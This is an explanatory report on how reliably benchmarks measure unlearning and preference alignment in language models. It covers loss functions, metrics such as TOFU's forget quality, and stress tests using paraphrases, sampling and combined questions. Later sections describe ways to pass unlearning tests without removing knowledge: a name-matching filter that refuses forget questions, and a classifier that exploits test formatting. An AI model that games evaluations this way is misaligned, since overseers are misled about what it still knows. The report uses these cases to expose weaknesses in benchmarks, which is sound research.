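# Reliability of evaluations of unlearning and preference alignment in language models

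## What are unlearning and preference alignment, and how are they scored?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage, and it writes by picking one token after another. Its developers set its parameters, often billions of numbers, by training it on huge collections of text until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Machine unlearning and preference alignment both change a model after this first training. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Preference alignment trains the model towards answers that people prefer or that other models score higher.

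Researchers compare methods in both fields by their scores. A score depends on the method, but also on the training and test data and, increasingly, on a second language model that grades the answers.

### Three goals of unlearning

The forget set is the examples or facts that an unlearning method should remove from a model, and the retain set is what the model should keep. The method turns the original model into an unlearned model. Training again from scratch without the forget set instead produces the retain model. Most methods adjust the existing parameters because retraining a large model for every removal request takes too much compute.

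*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning. Exact unlearning requires a model equivalent to the retain model. Two different models can agree on every question in a list, so no list of questions can establish equivalence. Someone must instead show that the training procedure left the data out. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that in some settings an auditor cannot verify unlearning even with a record of the whole training run.

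Approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model be statistically similar to the retain model. Its definitions resemble those of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can change a program's output. The appropriate test compares many outputs of the unlearned model with many from a retain model, so someone must train a retain model first.

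Heuristic unlearning aims for a model that does not produce the unwanted content, without using a retain model as a reference. Evaluators test it by trying to get the model to produce that content with plain questions, rephrased questions, or prompts designed to get past a refusal.

The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a person in the forget set. The name wasn't in the retain model's training data, so that model will guess a plausible city. An unlearned model that replies "I don't know" reveals nothing about the person, so it meets the heuristic goal, but its replies are easy to distinguish from the retain model's. The retain model will also sometimes guess correctly, so exact unlearning would not produce a forget accuracy of zero (no forget-set question answered correctly).

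### How unlearning methods train a model

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly by some standard. Most unlearning methods, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write it, minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta, D_F) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta, D_R)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D_F for the forget set and D_R for the retain set. The forget loss trains the model not to give the unwanted answers, the retain loss preserves its other behavior, and the two weights λ set the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in which two losses they use.

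Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training minimises the negative log probability of the correct answer y to a prompt x. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set and has no retain loss at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. As the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and on to one in a million, its logarithm goes from −0.7 to −4.6 to −13.8, and training can carry on downwards long after the answer has become hopelessly unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

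Gradient difference adds the missing retain loss. If L(D) is the average negative log probability of the answers in a data set D, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta) = -L(D_F) + L(D_R)$$

Maini and colleagues pair each forget example with one randomly drawn retain example, so the amount of computation grows only with the size of the forget set. The methods that used the retain set did better than those that did not, but none of the four they tried unlearned effectively.

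### Preference alignment, and why it resembles unlearning

The raw material of alignment is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual way to turn such pairs into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

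The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict human preference. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before alignment. The second stage is expensive and often unstable, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason for the interest in alternatives.

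The best-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective. They start from the model that would solve the RLHF problem perfectly and rearrange the formula for it. The reward of an answer then equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the solution makes that answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two answers to one prompt the extra term cancels. What remains contains no separate reward model, and the loss can run directly on the pairs:

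$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new model back.

For a single pair with β = 0.1, the two models are identical before training, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training then raises the log probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 6, the log-ratio difference is 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the difference had moved equally far in the wrong direction, to −10, the loss would be about 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so it is also about 0.31 if the log probability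 of the chosen answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 12.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed as a cure for collapse, follows from DPO in one step. They treat each forget-set answer as a rejected answer for which no chosen answer exists, and they delete the chosen term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

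With β = 0.1, a forget-set answer whose log probability has fallen by 10 gives the same 0.31 as the pair above, before multiplying by the constant 2/β. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, the NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The weight is 1 at the start, about 0.54 once the log probability has dropped by 10, and about 0.01 once it has dropped by 50. As β approaches 0, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues report that versions of NPO were the first methods to give reasonable results when the forget set made up half of the training data.

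Each field has borrowed methods from the other. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, use plain DPO to unlearn facts about a person, with a made-up description of the person as the chosen answer and the model's own account as the rejected one. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, align a model by making it unlearn bad answers. They do this to cut costs, since bad answers can be collected cheaply from user reports and deliberate attempts to provoke them, while good answers need paid annotators. They drew 150 random groups of 32 bad answers, had a LLaMA2 model unlearn each group, and measured how alignment changed. Unlearning some groups improved alignment, unlearning others made it worse, and the size of the effect varied a good deal.

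A first-order approximation in the same paper explains the spread. Unlearning an answer helps only when the parameter change that lowers the forget loss also raises the alignment score. The paper's method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), therefore gives each bad answer a weight, where zero means the answer is not unlearned. U2A searches for the weights that yield the best alignment, with a penalty that keeps the number of unlearned answers small. It measures alignment by the expected reward of the model's answers, so an error in that measure affects both what the model unlearns and its final score.

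Unlearning and preference alignment share evaluation problems because their methods overlap. Both train a model to make certain answers less likely, and researchers must then show, mostly from the model's output, that the intended answers changed and that the rest of the model's behavior did not get worse.

### The yardsticks for unlearning

Most unlearning scores are based on two simple measures, ROUGE-L and multiple-choice accuracy. ROUGE-L compares a model's answer with a reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference. For example, one reference answer in TOFU is the ten-word sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches eight of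 the ten words and scores 0.8, although the genre is wrong. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. With four options, blind guessing gives 25%, so that is the target for a model that has forgotten. A model that scored 5% would have to know the right answers in order to avoid them.

The common benchmarks differ in where the knowledge to be unlearned comes from. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) points out that researchers using TOFU and MUSE first teach a model the material through further training, while WMDP and RWKU test the removal of knowledge that an off-the-shelf model already has. Training a retain model is practical only when the material was taught this way, because researchers can repeat the short training without the forget set.

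To build the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models can only have learned the facts about them from these pairs. Llama-2-7B scored a ROUGE-L recall of 0.36 on the questions before this training and 0.98 after it, so a model that knows nothing about the authors can still score well above zero.

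The main score, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

GPT-4 writes five wrong answers in the same format as the paraphrase, and each answer's probability is adjusted for its length. If the paraphrase gets 0.4 and the wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model favours the truth. Using a paraphrase keeps the model from getting credit for the exact wording it saw in training. The researchers then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's over all forget-set questions. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets of ratios. It returns a p-value, called the forget quality, which is the probability of a gap at least that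 large if both sets came from one distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that the models differ. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on everything with a retain model, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Some papers, including *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), report the base-10 logarithm instead, which is −18.6 for this result.

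A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. By the standard large-sample formula, a largest gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40 with 40 questions (two authors) and about 0.0000002 with 400 questions (twenty authors). Two models can therefore have the same forget quality on forget sets of different sizes without having forgotten to the same degree.

TOFU's second score, model utility, measures how well the model retains the knowledge it should keep. It combines answer probability, ROUGE-L recall and the truth ratio on three sets of questions: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these nine numbers so that a single very low value sharply lowers the score, even when the other eight are high. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.80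 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books instead of invented authors, and judged methods by six criteria. By their count, TOFU covers two of these, knowledge of the forget set and usefulness on the retain set. To test verbatim memory, they give the model the opening of a forget-set passage and use ROUGE-L to measure how closely its continuation matches the original. To test knowledge, they ask questions that GPT-4 generated from the text and score the answers with ROUGE. They measure usefulness by asking the same kind of question about the retain set. They also track how results change as the forget set grows and as removal requests accumulate.

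The remaining criterion is privacy leakage. A model usually gives passages from its training data a higher probability than similar passages it has never seen, and a membership inference attack uses this difference to guess which passages were in the data. Lee and colleagues run such an attack on forget-set passages and on held-out ones and express its success as an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random forget-set passage as more familiar than a random held-out one. They then compare the unlearned model with the retain model:

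$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{unlearned} - \text{AUC}_{retain}}{\text{AUC}_{retain}}$$

The target is zero, and a method misses it by lowering the probability of the passages too little, so that they still look familiar, or too much, so that they look abnormal, which also shows that someone has tampered with them. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested on models with 7 billion parameters, most reduced both kinds of memory to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage. A method can thus stop a model from outputting the content and still leave it far from the retain model.

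The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (**WMDP**), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), consists of four-option questions written by experts on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *TULIP* (2026) describes a set of 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors, components and topics close to dangerous knowledge, but leave out the most dangerous facts. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Unlearning should lower accuracy towards 25%, the score expected from guessing. On the 1,273 biology questions, a guessing model's score can vary by two or three percentage points either way by chance, so small differences near 25% mean little.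 To check what abilities remain after unlearning, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

**RWKU**, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests the unlearning of 200 famous people. It supplies no forget text or retain text, so an unlearning method starts with only a name and the original model. Jin and colleagues have the model generate text about the person and use that as the forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 test items on the targets: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions of nine kinds, including role play, translation into other languages and added hints. All answers are scored by ROUGE-L recall. Another 11,379 items test neighbouring knowledge. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but should still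 be able to say who played Jack Torrance in the film.

### The yardsticks for alignment

Alignment has no retain model and usually no single right answer to compare with, so its benchmarks rely on judgments of quality. The most common score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, with ties counting half. A model with 400 wins, 45 ties and 360 losses has a win rate of 52.5%. A win rate can only be interpreted if the source of the reference answers is known, because weak reference answers raise any model's score.

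AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. An automated judge, which is a language model with a grading prompt, compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed reference model and picks the better one. The second version of AlpacaEval adds a win rate that corrects for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, reasoning and coding. The judge normally gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. A judge compares each answer with that of a baseline model.

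Unlearning researchers also use these tools. Singh and colleagues report the unlearned model's AlpacaEval win rate against the original model to measure how much unlearning has reduced the model's quality. A win rate near 50% means no overall loss of quality in the judge's comparisons.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives a similar result, whether the repeat uses a new run of the same test, a second grader, or a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run). It is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Researchers can check reliability by measuring again and looking at the spread. Validity is harder to check because researchers need cases where they already know the right verdict. Dorna and colleagues built such cases for TOFU by training 30 models on the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 comparable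 models without those facts. They then tested how well each score separated the two groups. ROUGE reached an AUC of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A test can give the same score every time and still fail to measure forgetting. Suppose an unlearning method only makes a model terse. Before unlearning, the model answered the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre with the full ten-word sentence and had a ROUGE-L recall of 1. Afterwards it replies "Historical Fiction", which matches two of the ten words and scores 0.2. If the same happens on all 400 questions in the forget set, the score falls by four fifths although the model has forgotten nothing. If the model also always writes its most probable token, its replies never vary, so every run of the test gives exactly 0.2.

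## How far does measured forgetting depend on the test questions?

Many unlearning papers measure forgetting with questions from the same few benchmarks. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. In 82% of them, the evaluation consisted of separate sets of forget questions and retain questions. Almost half used one of five benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. A weakness in these benchmarks' questions therefore affects a large part of the published evidence.

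New test questions can move every method's score in the same direction, or they can change which method scores best. Either change matters to someone who needs to know whether the knowledge is gone, but only a change in ranking matters to someone who just wants the best method available.

### Yes/no, multiple choice and open answers

Some TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether Kalkidan Abera's books are available in other languages. Singh and colleagues object that a model can get half of these right by guessing, which makes forgetting look less complete than it is. Yes/no questions can also make forgetting look more complete than it is. In the paper's four printed examples, the right answer is always "yes". If unlearning has merely made a model more inclined to say "no", it could get all four wrong while still knowing the authors' work.

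Multiple-choice scores can also depend on which letters hold the right answers. Suppose unlearning has damaged a model so that it always picks A. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, this model scores 25%, the target for a model that has forgotten. It scores 100% if every right answer is A and 0% if every right answer is D. A model that guesses at random scores about 25% in all three cases, so reordering the options is an easy way to tell the two models apart.

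The usual scoring makes such damage hard to see. The test program doesn't wait for the model to write anything; it compares the probabilities of the options and takes the highest. A model that can no longer write a sentence still gets a score. Singh and colleagues ran into this on Less Prominent Facts (LPF), their own set of 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. After unlearning, four of the methods they compared were almost level on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but far apart when a judge compared their written answers with the original model's:

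| Model | MMLU accuracy | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% | 50% |
| JensUn | 57.7% | 48% |
| NPO | 57.6% | 27% |
| Gradient difference | 57.5% | 22% |
| SimNPO | 57.7% | 10% |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO without the reference model, and JensUn is the paper's own method, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the material it should forget. MMLU tests general knowledge and the win rate tests writing quality, so their results can differ. Several of the models were repeating single tokens, yet these four methods would seem equally harmless judged by MMLU alone.

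In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about tests of forgetting. They reviewed twelve unlearning methods and found that when the papers introducing them used WMDP, they tested forgetting only with multiple-choice questions, never with open answers. In their own comparison on WMDP's biology questions, methods that push a model's output away from the original, such as gradient difference and NPO, often left the model unable to write coherent answers to forget questions. Methods that scramble the model's internal activations on forget text did less of this damage. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the activations towards a random vector.

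Neither open nor multiple-choice questions are always the stricter test of forgetting. Open answers matter most for models that have learned to refuse. Such a model may reply "I don't know" to every open question about a virus, but still give the right option the highest probability in a multiple-choice test, which leaves it no way to refuse. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that researchers had trained on running text to forget Harry Potter, but that still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

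Open answers also need a scoring rule, and the choice of rule can determine which method ranks best. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade replies to WMDP biology questions for relevance, rejection and helpfulness, each from 0 to 10. Together these grades make up the paper's "unlearning quality". Gradient ascent scored zero on all three. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.86, 0.04 and 0.19. A model that writes gibberish reveals no biology, so this score mostly measures how well a model refuses. The paper's own method, which trains models on refusals that include reasons, scored between 6.5 and 7.8. That is good evidence that the trained models refuse politely and relevantly, but weaker evidence that they have lost the knowledge.

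### Asking the same thing in other words

Most benchmarks test each fact with a single question or average over several. Singh and colleagues, whose protocol uses LPF, argue that a fact is forgotten only if no reasonable wording of the question gets the model to produce it.

1. Three small language models each write five paraphrases of a forget question, which gives 15 versions with the same meaning.
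2. The unlearned model answers each version.
3. It answers each version again with three randomly drawn retain questions and their answers placed in front, because such examples encourage a model to answer.
4. An automated judge, which the authors checked against human graders, decides for every reply whether it contains the right answer.
5. The fact counts as forgotten only if every reply is wrong.

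With N facts and k versions of each question, and with I_ij equal to 1 if the reply to version j of question i is right and 0 otherwise, the worst-case accuracy is

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le k} I_{ij}$$

Worst-case accuracy takes the maximum over all versions of a question, so it can be much higher than average accuracy. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly in only one version out of 30, its average accuracy is 3.3% and its worst-case accuracy is 100%. Adding versions can't lower the score, so a worst-case accuracy means little without the number of versions. The LPF results use 15 paraphrases and the RWKU results use 9, and that alone prevents a direct comparison between them.

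On LPF, the protocol raised the original model's score by 31 percentage points compared with asking a single question. It raised the scores of unlearned models by as much as 43 points, with the largest rise for RMU. When ten famous people were to be forgotten at once, the protocol raised scores on RWKU's direct questions by 17 points for the original model and by 6 to 28 points for the unlearned models.

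The original model's score rises too, because a single question also underestimates what an intact model knows. Part of the increase therefore has nothing to do with unlearning. It is fairer to compare the share of the original model's score that each method removed. The last two columns of this table show that share, calculated from the paper's RWKU results, which use the same judge for the single question and the worst case.

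| Model | Single question | Worst case | Removed, single question | Removed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1% | 78.6% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5% | 68.7% | 34% | 13% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% | 54% | 47% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 22.1% | 100% | 72% |

Even after this correction, every method looks less thorough than it did with one question, though the size of the correction differs between methods. NPO beats DPO on single questions but loses to it in the worst case, with the same judge and training, so the wording of questions can change how methods rank as well as their scores. This reversal is not very certain, because NPO's lead on single questions could be due to chance. The percentages fit a set of 131 questions, which would make that lead five questions and NPO's later deficit eleven.

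The same paper reports another change at the top of the ranking. Gradient difference ranks ahead of JensUn on ROUGE (1.6 versus 1.8, where lower is better) but behind it on worst-case accuracy (22.1% versus 6.1%, where lower is also better). The scoring and the question wording changed together, so these figures don't show which one changed the ranking.

Singh and colleagues describe RWKU's adversarial questions as a weaker test than their protocol. NPO scores 35% on the adversarial questions and 50% in the worst case on direct ones. Part of that difference arises because RWKU averages over its adversarial questions, whereas their protocol takes the maximum for each fact. Adding other question formats doesn't seem to make much difference once there are enough paraphrases. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank versions and hints on LPF, only NPO's score rose, from 3% to 4%.

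The group that designed the protocol and wrote LPF also proposed JensUn, the method that performed best. JensUn reaches a worst-case accuracy of 0% on LPF, compared with 12% for RMU and 32% for DPO. Every method in that comparison trained on five paraphrases of each forget question. These were generated with the same instruction as the test paraphrases but by a different model, so the test wording was new but similar in kind. In a second comparison, the group trained for longer on the original questions only. The order of the methods stayed much the same, with JensUn and gradient difference at 0%, NPO at 3%, RMU at 19% and SimNPO at 29%. This makes it less likely that the training paraphrases explain the result. The margin is still weak evidence until an independent group chooses the settings of the rival methods.

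Translating a question changes its wording more, and the evidence on its effect is weaker. Liao and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO what distinguishes type VI secretion systems, which bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells, from similar structures. The model produced meaningless characters in English but fluent text in Spanish, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that it had kept the knowledge. But the Spanish reply describes a woman's operation for tumours and doesn't mention bacteria. This shows that the training had disrupted the model's writing in English but not in Spanish, and doesn't show that the model could still recall the fact.

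### One answer or many

A model's reply also depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same question gives the same reply. Most chat products instead use sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Liao and colleagues use greedy decoding in their case studies to avoid "ambiguity and low-probability events". That makes the examples easy to repeat, but low-probability events are the ones that matter when testing whether a secret can get out.

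Suppose that an unlearned model gives the right answer to a question with probability p whenever it samples a reply. The probability that at least one of k independent replies is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a supposedly forgotten fact appears in p = 2% of replies, a user who generates k = 50 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of seeing it at least once. A test that uses greedy decoding would almost certainly get a wrong answer, since other replies are far more likely, and the fact would be counted as forgotten. With p = 0.01%, it takes 10,000 replies to reach a chance of about 63%, which is a lot for one person but very few for a service with millions of users.

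The choice of decoding can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. In a hypothetical test on 100 forget-set facts, a model has a 2% chance of answering each question correctly after method A. After method B, the model never answers 95 of the questions correctly and almost always answers the other five correctly. Greedy decoding gives A a forget accuracy of 0% and B 5%, so A looks better. With 50 samples per question, the model gives the right answer at least once for about 64 questions after A, but still only five after B.

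The numbers in this example are invented, and real models lie somewhere between the two extremes. The formula requires only that the replies be independent draws for one fixed prompt. It doesn't apply to the paraphrases of the previous section, because a model that fails on one wording is more likely than usual to fail on the next. A high result also needs to be compared with a retain model's, because a retain model will guess some answers correctly in fifty attempts.

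### Questions that mix what should go with what should stay

Nearly all benchmarks keep forget questions and retain questions separate, so a method can do well by learning to tell the two groups apart and treating them differently. Thaker and colleagues tried questions that belong to both groups. They used only plain English questions on the benchmark's own subject, with no tricks to get past a refusal.

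One test combines two existing TOFU questions in a single prompt. One prompt asks for the names of an author born in Astana and an author born in Accra. The first, Nikolai Abilov, is in the forget set, and the second, Adwoa Ampomah, is in the retain set. A retain model, trained without the forget set, makes up an answer to the first question and answers the second correctly. A model unlearned with preference optimization, which trains it to refuse, replied that it was not sure it could help, so it failed to name Ampomah. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and then corrupts their numerical representation, treated the whole prompt as a retain question and named both authors when it should have named only Ampomah.

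Each model then answered the retain question both alone and as half of a pair. Preference optimization and ECO scored high when the question was alone and much lower when it was paired. Gradient ascent's score hardly changed, but it was lower to begin with. The measured harm is thus on the retain side. The reply that named Abilov shows that the forget side can fail too, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

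Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the earlier study, extended the test to four benchmarks under the name BLUR. They took the original model's answer to each retain question as the reference and computed the ROUGE-L recall of the unlearned model's answers against it. These are some of the results, where "KL" marks an added penalty that keeps the model close to the original on the retain set:

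| Benchmark and method | Retain question alone | Combined with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| TOFU, gradient ascent + KL | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

On TOFU, the repeat matches the original finding, and gradient ascent moves from well behind NPO to just ahead of it. This is weak evidence for gradient ascent, because its answers to retain questions were already so poor that they had less room to get worse. On RWKU, the scores of all five tested methods fall steeply, but their order stays the same.

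It is hard to say how much of the fall comes from unlearning, because Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the combined questions. That score would be below 1, since even an intact model loses points under this measure when it words its second answer differently. In one of their examples, the original model starts with a prime p and a number a when asked only for Euler's theorem in number theory, but with the prime factors of a number n when asked for the theorem after a question about cloning a norovirus. The drop on RWKU, from 0.25 to 0.09, is large enough that unlearning probably contributes, but its share can't be measured without the original model's score.

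A multiple-choice version of the experiment includes the control. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions, which a model should still answer after unlearning WMDP, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text that RMU trains on. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been right. The correct answer stayed in place, so the change should have made the questions slightly easier, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But the RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30 points on college biology and by 28 points over all of MMLU, close to guessing. An RMU model with added latent adversarial training, which is meant to make unlearning harder to undo, did worse than guessing in every subject shown.

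This may happen because RMU trains the model to produce scrambled activations on text about dangerous biology, and a single term from that text seems to be enough to scramble the activations for the whole question. Ordinary retain questions never trigger the scrambling because they contain no such terms.

BLUR repeats this test with a longer list of terms and more methods, and finds a clear change in ranking. RMU's MMLU accuracy falls from 61.0% to 49.7%, which takes it from above gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB (another training-based method) to below all three. The other methods' scores change by less than two points, and some rise. Hu and colleagues suggest that methods which directly lower the probability of the forget-set terms make those terms easy to reject as answers. The weakness is therefore specific to RMU's way of unlearning.

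Two questions placed side by side are still easy to separate, so a harder test from the same paper uses 50 questions, written by GPT-4o, that need both kinds of knowledge at once. One asks how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. A model that has forgotten Harry Potter should still be able to discuss *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on forgetting (revealing no knowledge of Harry Potter) and on retention (being right about Tolkien). Most answers scored 5 on forgetting, but more than 80% scored below 3 on retention. A model unlearned with gradient ascent just repeated the question about the ring and the wand, which earned it 5 for forgetting and 1 for retention.

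That result illustrates how a model can look perfectly unlearned because it is useless. Like the paired questions, it doesn't show how much knowledge was lost, because the figures cover only unlearned models. The original, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, didn't know the subject well either. It answered the ring question by claiming that the One Ring is not a physical object. It is also unclear what a good answer would be. A retain model that had never read of the Elder Wand might make something up, and a careful one might say that it knows only the ring.

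### Passing the test without removing anything

A benchmark's questions are often so regular that a program can recognise them by their form. Nearly every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the full name of the author it is about. Thaker and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that searches the question and the reply for names in the forget set and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds one. The filter refused 100% of the forget questions for 2 and for 10 authors, and 99.7% for 20 authors, where one pair gave only a surname. It did not change the replies to any retain questions. The underlying model was the original one and still had all its knowledge.

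Whether this counts as cheating depends on the goal. A filter may be enough for a company that offers a model only through its own website, and it meets the heuristic aim of not producing the content as long as people use full names. But it would miss a question about "the author born in Astana in February 1952" if the reply also contained no name. The near-perfect score depends on how TOFU's questions are written and would not carry over to questions from real users.

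Something similar happened by accident with ECO on WMDP. The classifier in its first version learned from the test questions themselves. The standard test program opens each question with a line naming its topic. Most retain topics had names like "college biology", while no WMDP topic name contained "college". Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier separated the two groups perfectly with the opening line but was right only 37% of the time without it, worse than a coin toss.

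They also built a classifier to see how well one could do without training on the test questions. When trained on WMDP's collection of articles, it could not tell forget questions from retain questions, probably because exam questions look nothing like scientific articles. When trained on half of the exam questions and tested on the other half, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2%. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy only to 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. A method's ranking can therefore depend on whether its developers had seen questions in the test's format, which papers don't always make clear. The authors recommend that benchmarks hold back some questions in a format that developers have never seen.

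### The reference answers behind forget quality

TOFU's main score, forget quality, can change when someone writes different test answers, though it seems to avoid many of these problems because it compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and a retain model instead of grading replies. Each ratio compares five fixed wrong answers with one fixed paraphrase of the right answer.

Suppose that on a typical question the unlearned model gives the official paraphrase a probability of 0.1 and the wrong answers an average of 0.1, so its truth ratio is 1. If the retain model has the same ratio and this holds across the forget set, the two models are indistinguishable and forget quality is close to 1. Another correct paraphrase, which the training happened to affect less, might get 0.4 from the unlearned model and still get 0.1 from the retain model. The unlearned model's ratio would then drop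 to 0.25, while the retain model's would stay at 1. On 400 questions, a difference of that size would push forget quality to practically zero. The unlearned model is the same in both tests, but only the second shows that it still gives a correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

A new paraphrase would not change the comparison if it raised or lowered both models' ratios equally. But an unlearning method lowers the probability of the wording it trains on, and lowers the probability of other wordings by an amount that differs from method to method. Methods that strongly suppress one phrasing would benefit most from a reference close to it, so the choice of reference could change the ranking too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* criticizes scores that depend on particular references in this way.

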